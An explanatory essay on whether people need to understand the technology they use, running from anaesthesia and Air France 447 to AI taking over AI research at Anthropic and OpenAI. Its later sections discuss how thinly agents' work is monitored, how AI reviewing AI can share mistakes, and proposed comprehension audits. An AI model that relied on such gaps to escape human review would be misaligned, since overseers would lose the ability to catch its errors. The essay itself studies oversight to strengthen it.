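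People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. Later studies found it in children and experts as well. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. They seem to be fairly good at judging whether they can do something but bad at judging whether they can explain it. Participants who couldn't explain how a can opener works had presumably used one for years, and probably continued to do so.

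Using a device successfully may itself cause the illusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Because the same question covers both, people may mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how it works. However, the drop in ratings doesn't measure exactly how much a person was missing about zips. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also exposes the illusion about unrelated things, so part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence.

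This means ignorance does little to slow technology, because people have to notice that they don't understand something before they can refuse to use it for that reason.

### Anaesthesia

Doctors have used general anaesthesia since the 1840s, though researchers still disagree about how it works. This makes it a better test case than a can opener, which somebody can explain.

William Morton successfully used ether as an anaesthetic in 1846. Around 1900, work by Meyer and Overton led to the theory that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. As *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* recounts, researchers later turned to ion channels, the pores in those membranes that let charged particles through, but it is still unclear which channels matter most. Many researchers now study whole circuits in the brain.

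Researchers have learned a great deal about how anaesthetics work. Propofol, the most common drug for putting patients to sleep and keeping them asleep, strengthens the effect of GABA, a chemical that quietens nerve cells. Ketamine works mainly by blocking NMDA receptors, and can make the outer layer of the brain more active. Yet both make people unconscious. *Effects of ketamine and propofol on muscarinic plateau potentials* concludes that these known actions don't seem to fully explain how the drugs alter consciousness.

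Even the usual account of propofol is in dispute. *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?* compares the concentrations at which the drug has half its maximum effect on different targets. That concentration is 5.44 micromoles per litre for the most common type of GABA receptor in the human brain, but only 3.13 for one type of acetylcholine receptor. If researchers classified propofol by the target it affects at the lowest concentration, they would not call it a GABA drug. But this doesn't show that propofol causes unconsciousness through the acetylcholine receptor.

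*Windows to Consciousness* cites a figure from *The Lancet* that more than 300 million people a year have a general anaesthetic. Anaesthetists can manage this because they know how much of a drug a patient needs, how soon it wears off and what it does to breathing and blood pressure. They also know why it is dangerous for a patient to stop breathing, and can use a machine to breathe for the patient. They have explanatory understanding of the lungs and the circulation, where a failure would kill, and do not need a complete theory of unconsciousness.

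The comparison with AI is imperfect. Propofol is the same molecule in every hospital and every year, so what doctors learned about it in 1995 still helps them treat patients today. A company that replaces its language model has to collect much of its evidence again.

### Where the complexity goes

If users can stay ignorant, somebody else usually has to know more. The computer scientist Larry Tesler expressed this as a law of conservation of complexity. As the interface designer Bruce Tognazzini explains it, nobody can reduce the complexity of a task, only shift it between the user, the application programmer and the operating system programmer. Under MS-DOS, an operating system that people controlled by typing commands, users had to handle much of this complexity. The move to windows and menus shifted a large part of it to programmers.

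Taken literally, the law is too strong, since a badly designed form can be harder to use than the task requires, and a better form removes the extra work. The law also leaves out how often somebody has to do the work. The maker of a ship's chronometer did the hard work once, and navigators benefited on every voyage.

Tognazzini added a law of commuting, that the time people spend travelling to work stays the same because they move further away when the roads get faster. Similarly, when software becomes easier, people take on harder tasks, as they did in going from simple sketchpads to Photoshop. If a chart of the total complexity of computing a century from now showed the user's share at its present width, the other end of the chart might be "in the next county". Tognazzini concluded that designers and programmers would have work for at least the next hundred years.

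That prediction assumes that the programmers are people, which Tesler's law does not require. The user's share can stay just as small if an AI system writes both the application and the operating system. Who wrote the software matters when something breaks. Suppose the owner of a bakery pays 40 staff by pressing one button, and one month the overtime is wrong. If people wrote the payroll program, one of them can find and read the overtime rule. If an AI system wrote it and nobody has read it, the owner can ask the AI to find the fault, and this will often work. But if the AI got the overtime law wrong when it wrote the program, it may make the same mistake when it checks the program, and the owner has nobody else to ask.

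### The irony of automation

The best argument that using a machine requires understanding it is that ignorance does little harm until the machine fails, and then does a great deal. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants and aircraft.

Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both. Nobody can watch a display attentively for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Skills also fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when the machine fails, which is likely to happen when the task is unusually hard.

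If a computer makes the decisions because it can take more factors into account and work faster than a person, a person can't check those decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge also saw that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand and still relied on skills from those years, which their successors would lack. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which almost never need human intervention, may require the most spending on training.

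### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight's last minutes from the flight recorders in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit.

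At 2:10 a.m. UTC, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode that does not stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft.

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the copilot at the controls raised it, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly normally.

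A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The copilot applied full power and kept raising the nose, which the BEA compares to the recommended response at low altitude. The warning became misleading because the computers disregarded the angle of the wings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, so it stopped while the stall was at its worst. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. He responded at least twice by raising the nose. The captain came back after about 90 seconds but did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, and everyone on board died.

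The pilots knew part of what had happened. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one of them said "we've lost the speeds". The procedure for this was mainly to hold suitable nose-angle and engine settings until the speed readings returned, and the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. Neither pilot called for the procedure. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the cockpit screen listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, without naming the cause. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand or deal with unreliable speed readings at high altitude.

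The BEA thought that understanding the physics of high-altitude flight "could have considerably helped" the pilots to anticipate what would happen. Air France's manual explained the subject in 38 pages, but the copilots couldn't apply that explanation in the one minute they had.

This supports Bainbridge, but it doesn't show that using a machine requires understanding all of it. The pilots didn't need to know how the flight computers' programs worked, and the passengers didn't need to know anything. A message naming the fault might have been enough, or a drill that the pilots had practised until they could do it without thinking. But even with a drill, pilots have to work out which fault they have while several alarms distract them. The BEA compares procedures to a dictionary, in which a crew must first find the right entry.

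Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise before. They often failed to apply the procedure, and many doubted the stall warning, but none of the known cases had led to a serious departure from the flight path. Airbus, the airline and the regulators concluded that the existing procedure kept the risk under control, and concentrated on replacing the probes. The crews' poor understanding was easy to overlook because for years it had done almost no harm.

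### Learning a skill with an AI assistant

Pilots learn to fly before they learn to supervise an autopilot, but programmers who start with AI may never acquire the skill that Bainbridge expected operators to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a software library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. Most of the programmers had at least seven years' experience.

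Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the participants an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The group with AI scored about 50% and the other group about 65%. (The paper reports a 17% difference, but the gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to find errors.

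The AI didn't save a statistically significant amount of time. It did help people finish, since four of the 26 without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the people with AI and sorted them by how they had used it:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
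| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Participants who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as those who had no AI. But the groups were tiny, and because people chose their own methods, the more curious programmers may have both asked better questions and learned more. Participants also received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to study a library they might never use again.

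Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people did better on a test taken without AI if they had earlier had access to an AI assistant. Most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, using AI made people worse at working unaided afterwards. In both cases, people who used AI for explanations or hints did better than people who had it do the work. Here too, participants chose for themselves how to use it.

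AI assistance can therefore build understanding or replace it, and the finished work may look the same either way. All but one of Shen and Tamkin's groups took 19 to 24 minutes, so a manager who looked only at completed tasks could hardly tell which programmers would be able to repair the code later.

### Do people refuse what they can't understand?

If customers turned down opaque products, competition would keep products understandable even when people could use them without understanding them. Experiments on how people choose between human and computer advice give this idea only limited support.

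In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants tie their pay either to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. The model's mistakes put them off more than a person's did. In a later study, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, although nobody had explained the model to them.

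Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from people. Professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight, which made them less accurate. One difference is that Dietvorst and colleagues had shown people the model's errors first. Most buyers probably start out more like the participants in *Algorithm Appreciation*, and change their minds when a product makes mistakes.

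Patients want to understand medical decisions, or at least to feel that they do. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were more reluctant to rely on an algorithm than on a doctor partly because they believed they understood the doctor's decisions better. When they had to explain how each makes a diagnosis, their confidence in their understanding fell more for the doctor than for the algorithm. Rozenblit and Keil found the same illusion of understanding with everyday objects. A brief explanation of the algorithm made people more willing to use it. A company can supply such an explanation without understanding its product very well, so patients' demand for understanding does little to keep technology understood.

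### What the law asks for

Laws can require people to understand a technology even when its customers do not insist on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks assess borrowers. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The Act also warns against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

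This requires a limited kind of explanatory understanding. An overseer has to know that a hiring system does badly with applicants who changed careers, which tests can show, but doesn't have to know which neurons are responsible. Bainbridge's objection still applies. If the system makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 applications and the overseer reviews 200 a day, the overseer must stay alert all week to catch a single error.

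The Act originally scheduled these requirements for August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Some writers want more than Article 14 requires. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) argue that "meaningful human control" exists only if people understand how a system makes its decisions and can intervene effectively. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu concede that it has no generally accepted definition, which makes it hard to write into law.

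American bank regulators have long asked banks for something like an understanding of their models. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money through a faulty model, they told banks to check that a model's design made sense as well as compare its predictions with what happened. If a supplier kept its code secret, a bank could rely more on testing. The guidance that replaced it in 2026 doesn't cover generative AI. Under this guidance, regulators therefore expect banks to examine an ordinary credit-scoring formula more closely than a language model that nobody can fully explain. Banks still have a general duty to manage their risks, and the omission doesn't mean that regulators are satisfied with chatbots.

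Courts can also punish companies after a failure. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over flight 447, reversing a 2023 acquittal. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports the court's view that the companies could have prevented the crash by dealing sooner with known risks, including icing and inadequate pilot training. The court fined each company 225,000 euros, the maximum according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airbus (2026) said it would appeal. The verdict didn't require pilots to be able to explain everything in the cockpit.

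### Where competition rewards ignorance

Understanding takes time, and competitors may not wait. Shen and Tamkin saw this on a small scale in their early trials. In one, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about 25% still did, despite stricter warnings.

In the main experiment, the programmers who let AI write everything finished in 19.5 minutes, while those who also asked for explanations took 24. If that difference held up in ordinary work, a firm that did without explanations would get the same code in about a fifth less time. It would save that time immediately, but would suffer from not understanding the code only when it failed, perhaps two years later and in another department. A firm that sells cheap photo filters may never suffer such a loss, but a firm that runs hospital equipment may lose more from a failure than it saved by skipping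 the explanations.

### Reliability and recovery

Usability only requires that a product be reliable and that someone can deal with its failures. People will keep using a product they can't explain if it usually works and somebody can make the situation safe when it doesn't. Whether making it safe requires understanding the product depends on the kind of failure.

People can rely on testing without understanding a technology when failures are frequent enough to measure, future conditions resemble present ones and they can stop using it safely. A firm whose email sorter goes wrong can switch it off, have staff sort the messages and install last month's version without finding out why it failed. Anaesthetists can similarly work without fully understanding unconsciousness, because they can stop giving the drug and support the patient's breathing until it wears off.

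Pilots can't stop an aircraft at 35,000 feet when something goes wrong. When people can't stop and haven't rehearsed the failure, someone has to work out what is happening before they can choose what to do. That person doesn't have to be the user, since a driver can call a mechanic, but they have to be available in time. The pilots of flight 447 had about a minute before their problem became far harder to solve.

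An AI system could diagnose faults, and people could check its record on common ones as they would check any other product's. Its record on rare faults is harder to check because there are few past cases. A firm that relies on AI for rare faults has to trust its diagnosis with little evidence, unless the firm keeps some people who understand the technology well enough to question it.

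## Are people still a necessary step in AI research?

AI companies now leave much of their own research to AI, so they too have to decide how much of the work people should still understand. The time people need to understand it matters more as the rest of the research gets faster.

Suppose people do a share *h* of a project at their usual speed, and AI does the rest *s* times faster than people used to. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

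1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table gives some examples.

| Human share of the work | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If people do a tenth of the work, the project can never go more than ten times faster, because their tenth takes as long as ever even if AI finishes the rest instantly. Once AI is 100 times faster than people, making it faster still hardly helps, but cutting the human share from 10% to 1% makes the project more than five times faster. (The model in which software does all the research sets *h* at zero.)

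Suppose a project used to take 100 days, including five for people to choose the questions and judge the results, and another five for them to read the work until somebody understood it. Skipping the reading would have saved 5% of the time. If AI does the other 90 days of work 100 times faster and the human steps take as long as before, the project takes 10.9 days with the reading and 5.9 without it, so skipping the reading saves 46%.

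In practice, AI can often run the next experiment while somebody reads about the last one, but the formula assumes that it has to wait. When AI doesn't wait, reading causes no delay, but the readers fall further behind every week unless they can read as fast as the AI works.

### Code and experiments at Anthropic

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes how much of the company's work its language model Claude had taken over. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent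 claimed to produce about four times as much as they would without AI, which Anthropic thinks is also somewhat too high.

Engineers can't read code eight times faster than before, and Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck. It expects engineers to stop writing code and only review it, and their reviewing speed could then limit AI development. A version of Claude now checks every proposed change before it is added to the codebase. Anthropic calculated that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers missed and that caused past failures of its website claude.ai.

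Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the program run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude's average speed-up was about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. People can benefit from the faster program without understanding it, because they can time it and run the checks.

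Agents based on Claude have also designed all the experiments in a research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

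### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement, using real sessions in which researchers had worked with Claude on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 was judged to have the better idea 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 64% of the time.

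Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had judged badly, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. It also tested 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic doesn't give the real ratio of strong moves to weak ones, but if it were four to one, a model that won 20% of the time against strong moves and 64% against weak ones would win about 29% overall.

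The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because both models were tested on the same moments. But there were only 129 of them, so each percentage could easily be eight points too high or too low.

### The newest figures

AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. None of the work that Anthropic measured ran without people.

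The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* how Anthropic arrived at the figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was, so the figure is Claude's estimate of its own share of the work.

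IT之家 also reports that monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look and passes the 50 or so highest-priority records to people. That is about one flagged record in 2,000, although staff can also read the work of agents they started themselves.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that agents at the company do three days' work for every day that its human researchers do. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

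*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises further detail that OpenAI published in November. Agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They did well at checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Some researchers used up to $23,000 of computing power a day on coding agents.

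### Is research as a whole going faster?

A company whose engineers merge eight times as much code does not necessarily make progress eight times as fast. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's overall progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

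If AI made part of the work four times faster, as Anthropic's staff guessed, and the overall pace really did double, then by the bottleneck formula roughly a third of the work did not speed up at all. Some of that third may be people reading and thinking, and some may be time spent waiting for computers.

Outsiders can't tell whether people are still a necessary step in AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

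Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently" cross the threshold, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold even then. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

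### Who still reads the code

The figures above count what AI does but don't measure what the staff understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI's work will overwhelm people long before any single piece becomes too hard for an expert to understand. They quote several people at the laboratories who already seem overwhelmed.

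The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of work driven by models. "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", he added. A colleague who posts as roon wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of OpenAI's model Astra to read what another has produced, although people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These people may not be typical, but they work where automation has gone furthest.

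Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of the same change in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, which merged between 54,000 and 162,000 proposed changes per quarter. They compared early 2024, when they could detect no AI-written changes, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end of that period, 17% of changes carried traces of AI, and the true share is probably higher because many programmers who use AI leave no trace of it. The median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code as in 2024.

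People still review most changes. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes without signs of AI, and that share stayed steady. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight. The exception is a group of 42 accounts that each submitted at least 300 changes in some quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but less than 30% by 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the share fell only to about 40%.

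Human reviewers also leave fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its 2024 level for changes with signs of AI, and to 46% for the rest. If each contributor submits nearly three times as much code and comments per line have fallen by somewhat more than half, the total number of comments has stayed about the same or risen a little. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers have become less careful, since the same amount of human attention now has to cover far more code.

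A comment is an imperfect sign of understanding, since a reviewer can understand a change and have nothing to add. AI tools may also catch the small mistakes that reviewers used to point out. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive" of reduced attention, which seems about right.

### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose that outside experts test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Their comprehension audit resembles the oral defence of a thesis:

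1. Auditors with access to a company's code and experiments pick a contribution, such as a new way of training a model. They study it without telling the people responsible.
2. They call those people to a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
3. For perhaps 90 minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions.
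4. The auditors decide on a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must suspend the release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the contributors have made up the gap. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

The audit tests collective understanding, so no one person has to answer every important question as long as somebody in the meeting can answer each one. The contributors must have in-depth knowledge of the design, the behaviour of the code and the reasons for their decisions. They don't have to explain why the finished model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can. An audit would therefore protect the knowledge of how people built a model, even though they could still be unable to explain the model itself.

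Auditors would examine only a sample. If nobody properly understands a share *p* of the contributions, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits will find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If people fail to understand 25% of contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such failure. Reaching the same chance takes 90 audits if the share is 5%, and about 460 if it is 1%. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding one dangerous change that nobody understood. To find that, auditors would have to look for warning signs, such as a large change that went through with hardly any discussion.

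Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. The grading is untested, and two auditors might disagree about whether a hesitant answer shows ignorance or nerves. In the proposed pilot, auditors would grade the same answers separately, then check whether they agree at least 90% of the time.

### What audits would cost

The pilot would consist of about 22 audits over three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that it would take 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time needed to train the auditors and give them access. Even at $500 an hour, that comes to $575,000. One of OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents would spend about that much in 25 days at the highest reported rate.

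The reading staff would have to do all year to prepare for an audit would slow a company down much more. In the example of the 100-day project, a company that keeps its five days of reading needs 10.9 days, and a rival that drops them needs 5.9. The rival could complete nearly two projects while the first company completed one. This disadvantage would grow as AI got faster, so the companies furthest ahead in automation would lose the most by agreeing to the audits.

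Companies also have a commercial reason to understand the work. A company that wastes a three-month training run because nobody understood a change to the data may lose more than it saved by not reading about the change, although it sees the saving before the loss.

Bodkin and colleagues are fairly hopeful that companies would accept audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic wants governments to make this compulsory. But neither promise covers tests of what the staff understand. The market for auditors is also small, and many depend on the companies to grant them access. The redactions in METR's assessment show how much control a company can keep over what an outside evaluator publishes.

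A pilot seems realistic, since it is cheap and would not require the company to stop anything. Binding audits are much less likely unless a law requires them for every leading company. Bodkin and colleagues also think such a law would best protect the audits from pressure to weaken them. Similarly, Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause development if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it.

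### Research that AI still does badly

The best evidence that laboratories still need people comes from tasks without an obvious right answer. Anthropic reports that Claude is still much worse than skilled people at choosing goals, in engineering as well as in research. People are also still better at picking problems worth solving, telling reliable results from doubtful ones and knowing when to give up on an approach. This is Anthropic's own judgement, but the company has little commercial reason to understate Claude's abilities.

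The gap between AI and people is smaller for writing code that another engineer can understand and build on. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026. Readable code matters most if people will have to repair the program later, so a company that expects AI to do the repairs may care about it less.

In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that public models are quickly getting better at work that matters for AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every four months. In March 2024 Claude could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, and two years later it could complete tasks that take them 12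 hours.

But METR's November evaluation also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models probably do worse on such tasks partly because of how developers train them. A computer can check thousands of programs a day and reward the ones that work, but finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing may take a year.

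Even on ordinary tasks, AI models can do better in tests than at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The length of task that the same models can complete 80% of the time is 33 times as long in the METR-based estimates as in OpenAI's figures, and 41 times as long as in Google's. Real work may include some tasks that nobody could complete as described, which would make the models look worse than they are.

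The rate at which AI is improving is more certain than its current level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. If work inside the laboratories followed the same trend, a 33-fold gap between tests and practice would leave practice only about 20 months behind tests, because 33 is about five doublings of four months each. Naam denies that this work follows the trend, because OpenAI's internal task lengths grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend would imply.

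AI may keep advancing without the best researchers' judgement. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress between them comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at this, so each person could direct far more work, even if people always had to choose the direction. By the bottleneck formula, though, those human choices would then limit the pace of research.

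### Can laboratories skip the understanding?

People are still a necessary step in AI research, mainly because they choose better questions than AI does and are better at recognising when a result is worthless. Relying on them slows the research, but they can do much of this work without understanding the research in detail. A manager can approve a new training method because the resulting model scored better, without ever finding out what the method does. Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "leads" requires a person to approve the result, which takes far less time than understanding it. So the need for understanding slows research only where a company or a law requires people to understand the work, and some researchers already work without understanding much of it.

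Competent judgement probably depends on some understanding. METR's staff, for example, presumably had to know a lot about testing AI to see that none of the tests the models designed was useful. But a laboratory can get by for a while with only a few such people, even if they never look at much of its work.

The danger depends on how soon someone notices a mistake. If Claude makes a program faster but introduces an error, the correctness checks may catch it within minutes, and an engineer can restore the old version. A flaw in how the company trains a model is worse. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the company might never notice it, or might have to retrain the model to remove it. If that model then helps build the next one, the flaw can spread.

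AI can check AI's work, but the checker may share the mistake. At Anthropic, copies of Claude write most of the code, review it, judge whether a session succeeded and estimate how much of the work Claude leads. If all the copies misunderstood the same thing, the reviews, judgments and estimates could all look fine despite the error. A person who understood the work and had time to check it might notice.

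A laboratory can also stop trying to understand its own research more easily than it can start again. The plant operators Bainbridge described lost their skills when machines took over, and the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned less when AI wrote their code. If the laboratory discovered a serious flaw after two years, it would have two years of research to catch up on and fewer people able to understand it.

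## Can human understanding catch up afterwards?

A laboratory's staff could catch up on two years of research that nobody had understood only if they were capable of understanding it and had time to do so while new work kept arriving. Philosophers have long argued about whether there are things people can never understand. In 2026 mathematicians began to find out how long catching up takes in practice.

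### Is anything beyond people altogether?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that has an explanation. He calls people "universal explainers", by analogy with universal computers. A laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory, because both can carry out the same basic steps. Deutsch thinks the same holds for minds that can create explanations. A superhuman mind might be faster and keep track of more at once, but people can make up for both by taking more time and using paper and computers.

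A limited system can become universal in one step, as number systems did. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits whose value depends on their position can express any whole number. If human thought crossed a similar threshold, Vinge's dog is a poor comparison for people. A thousand years of fast thinking wouldn't help the dog because, unlike people, it can't create explanations.

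The analogy with computers is incomplete, however, because a person could work out a language model's next word by hand without understanding why the model produced it. Deutsch knows that following steps isn't enough, and holds that explaining takes creativity, which nobody yet knows how to program. The claim that people can understand everything is therefore a conjecture about creativity, which the theory of computing doesn't prove.

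Deutsch also argues that believing in things beyond human understanding is like believing in the supernatural. This seems too strong, because an explanation could exist but be too long for anyone to learn. Logicians have shown that for any fixed set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some short statements have only enormously long proofs. Better axioms or concepts may shorten some of these proofs. But if an explanation took 300 years to learn and nobody could shorten it, no one would understand it, even though the only obstacles were speed and memory.

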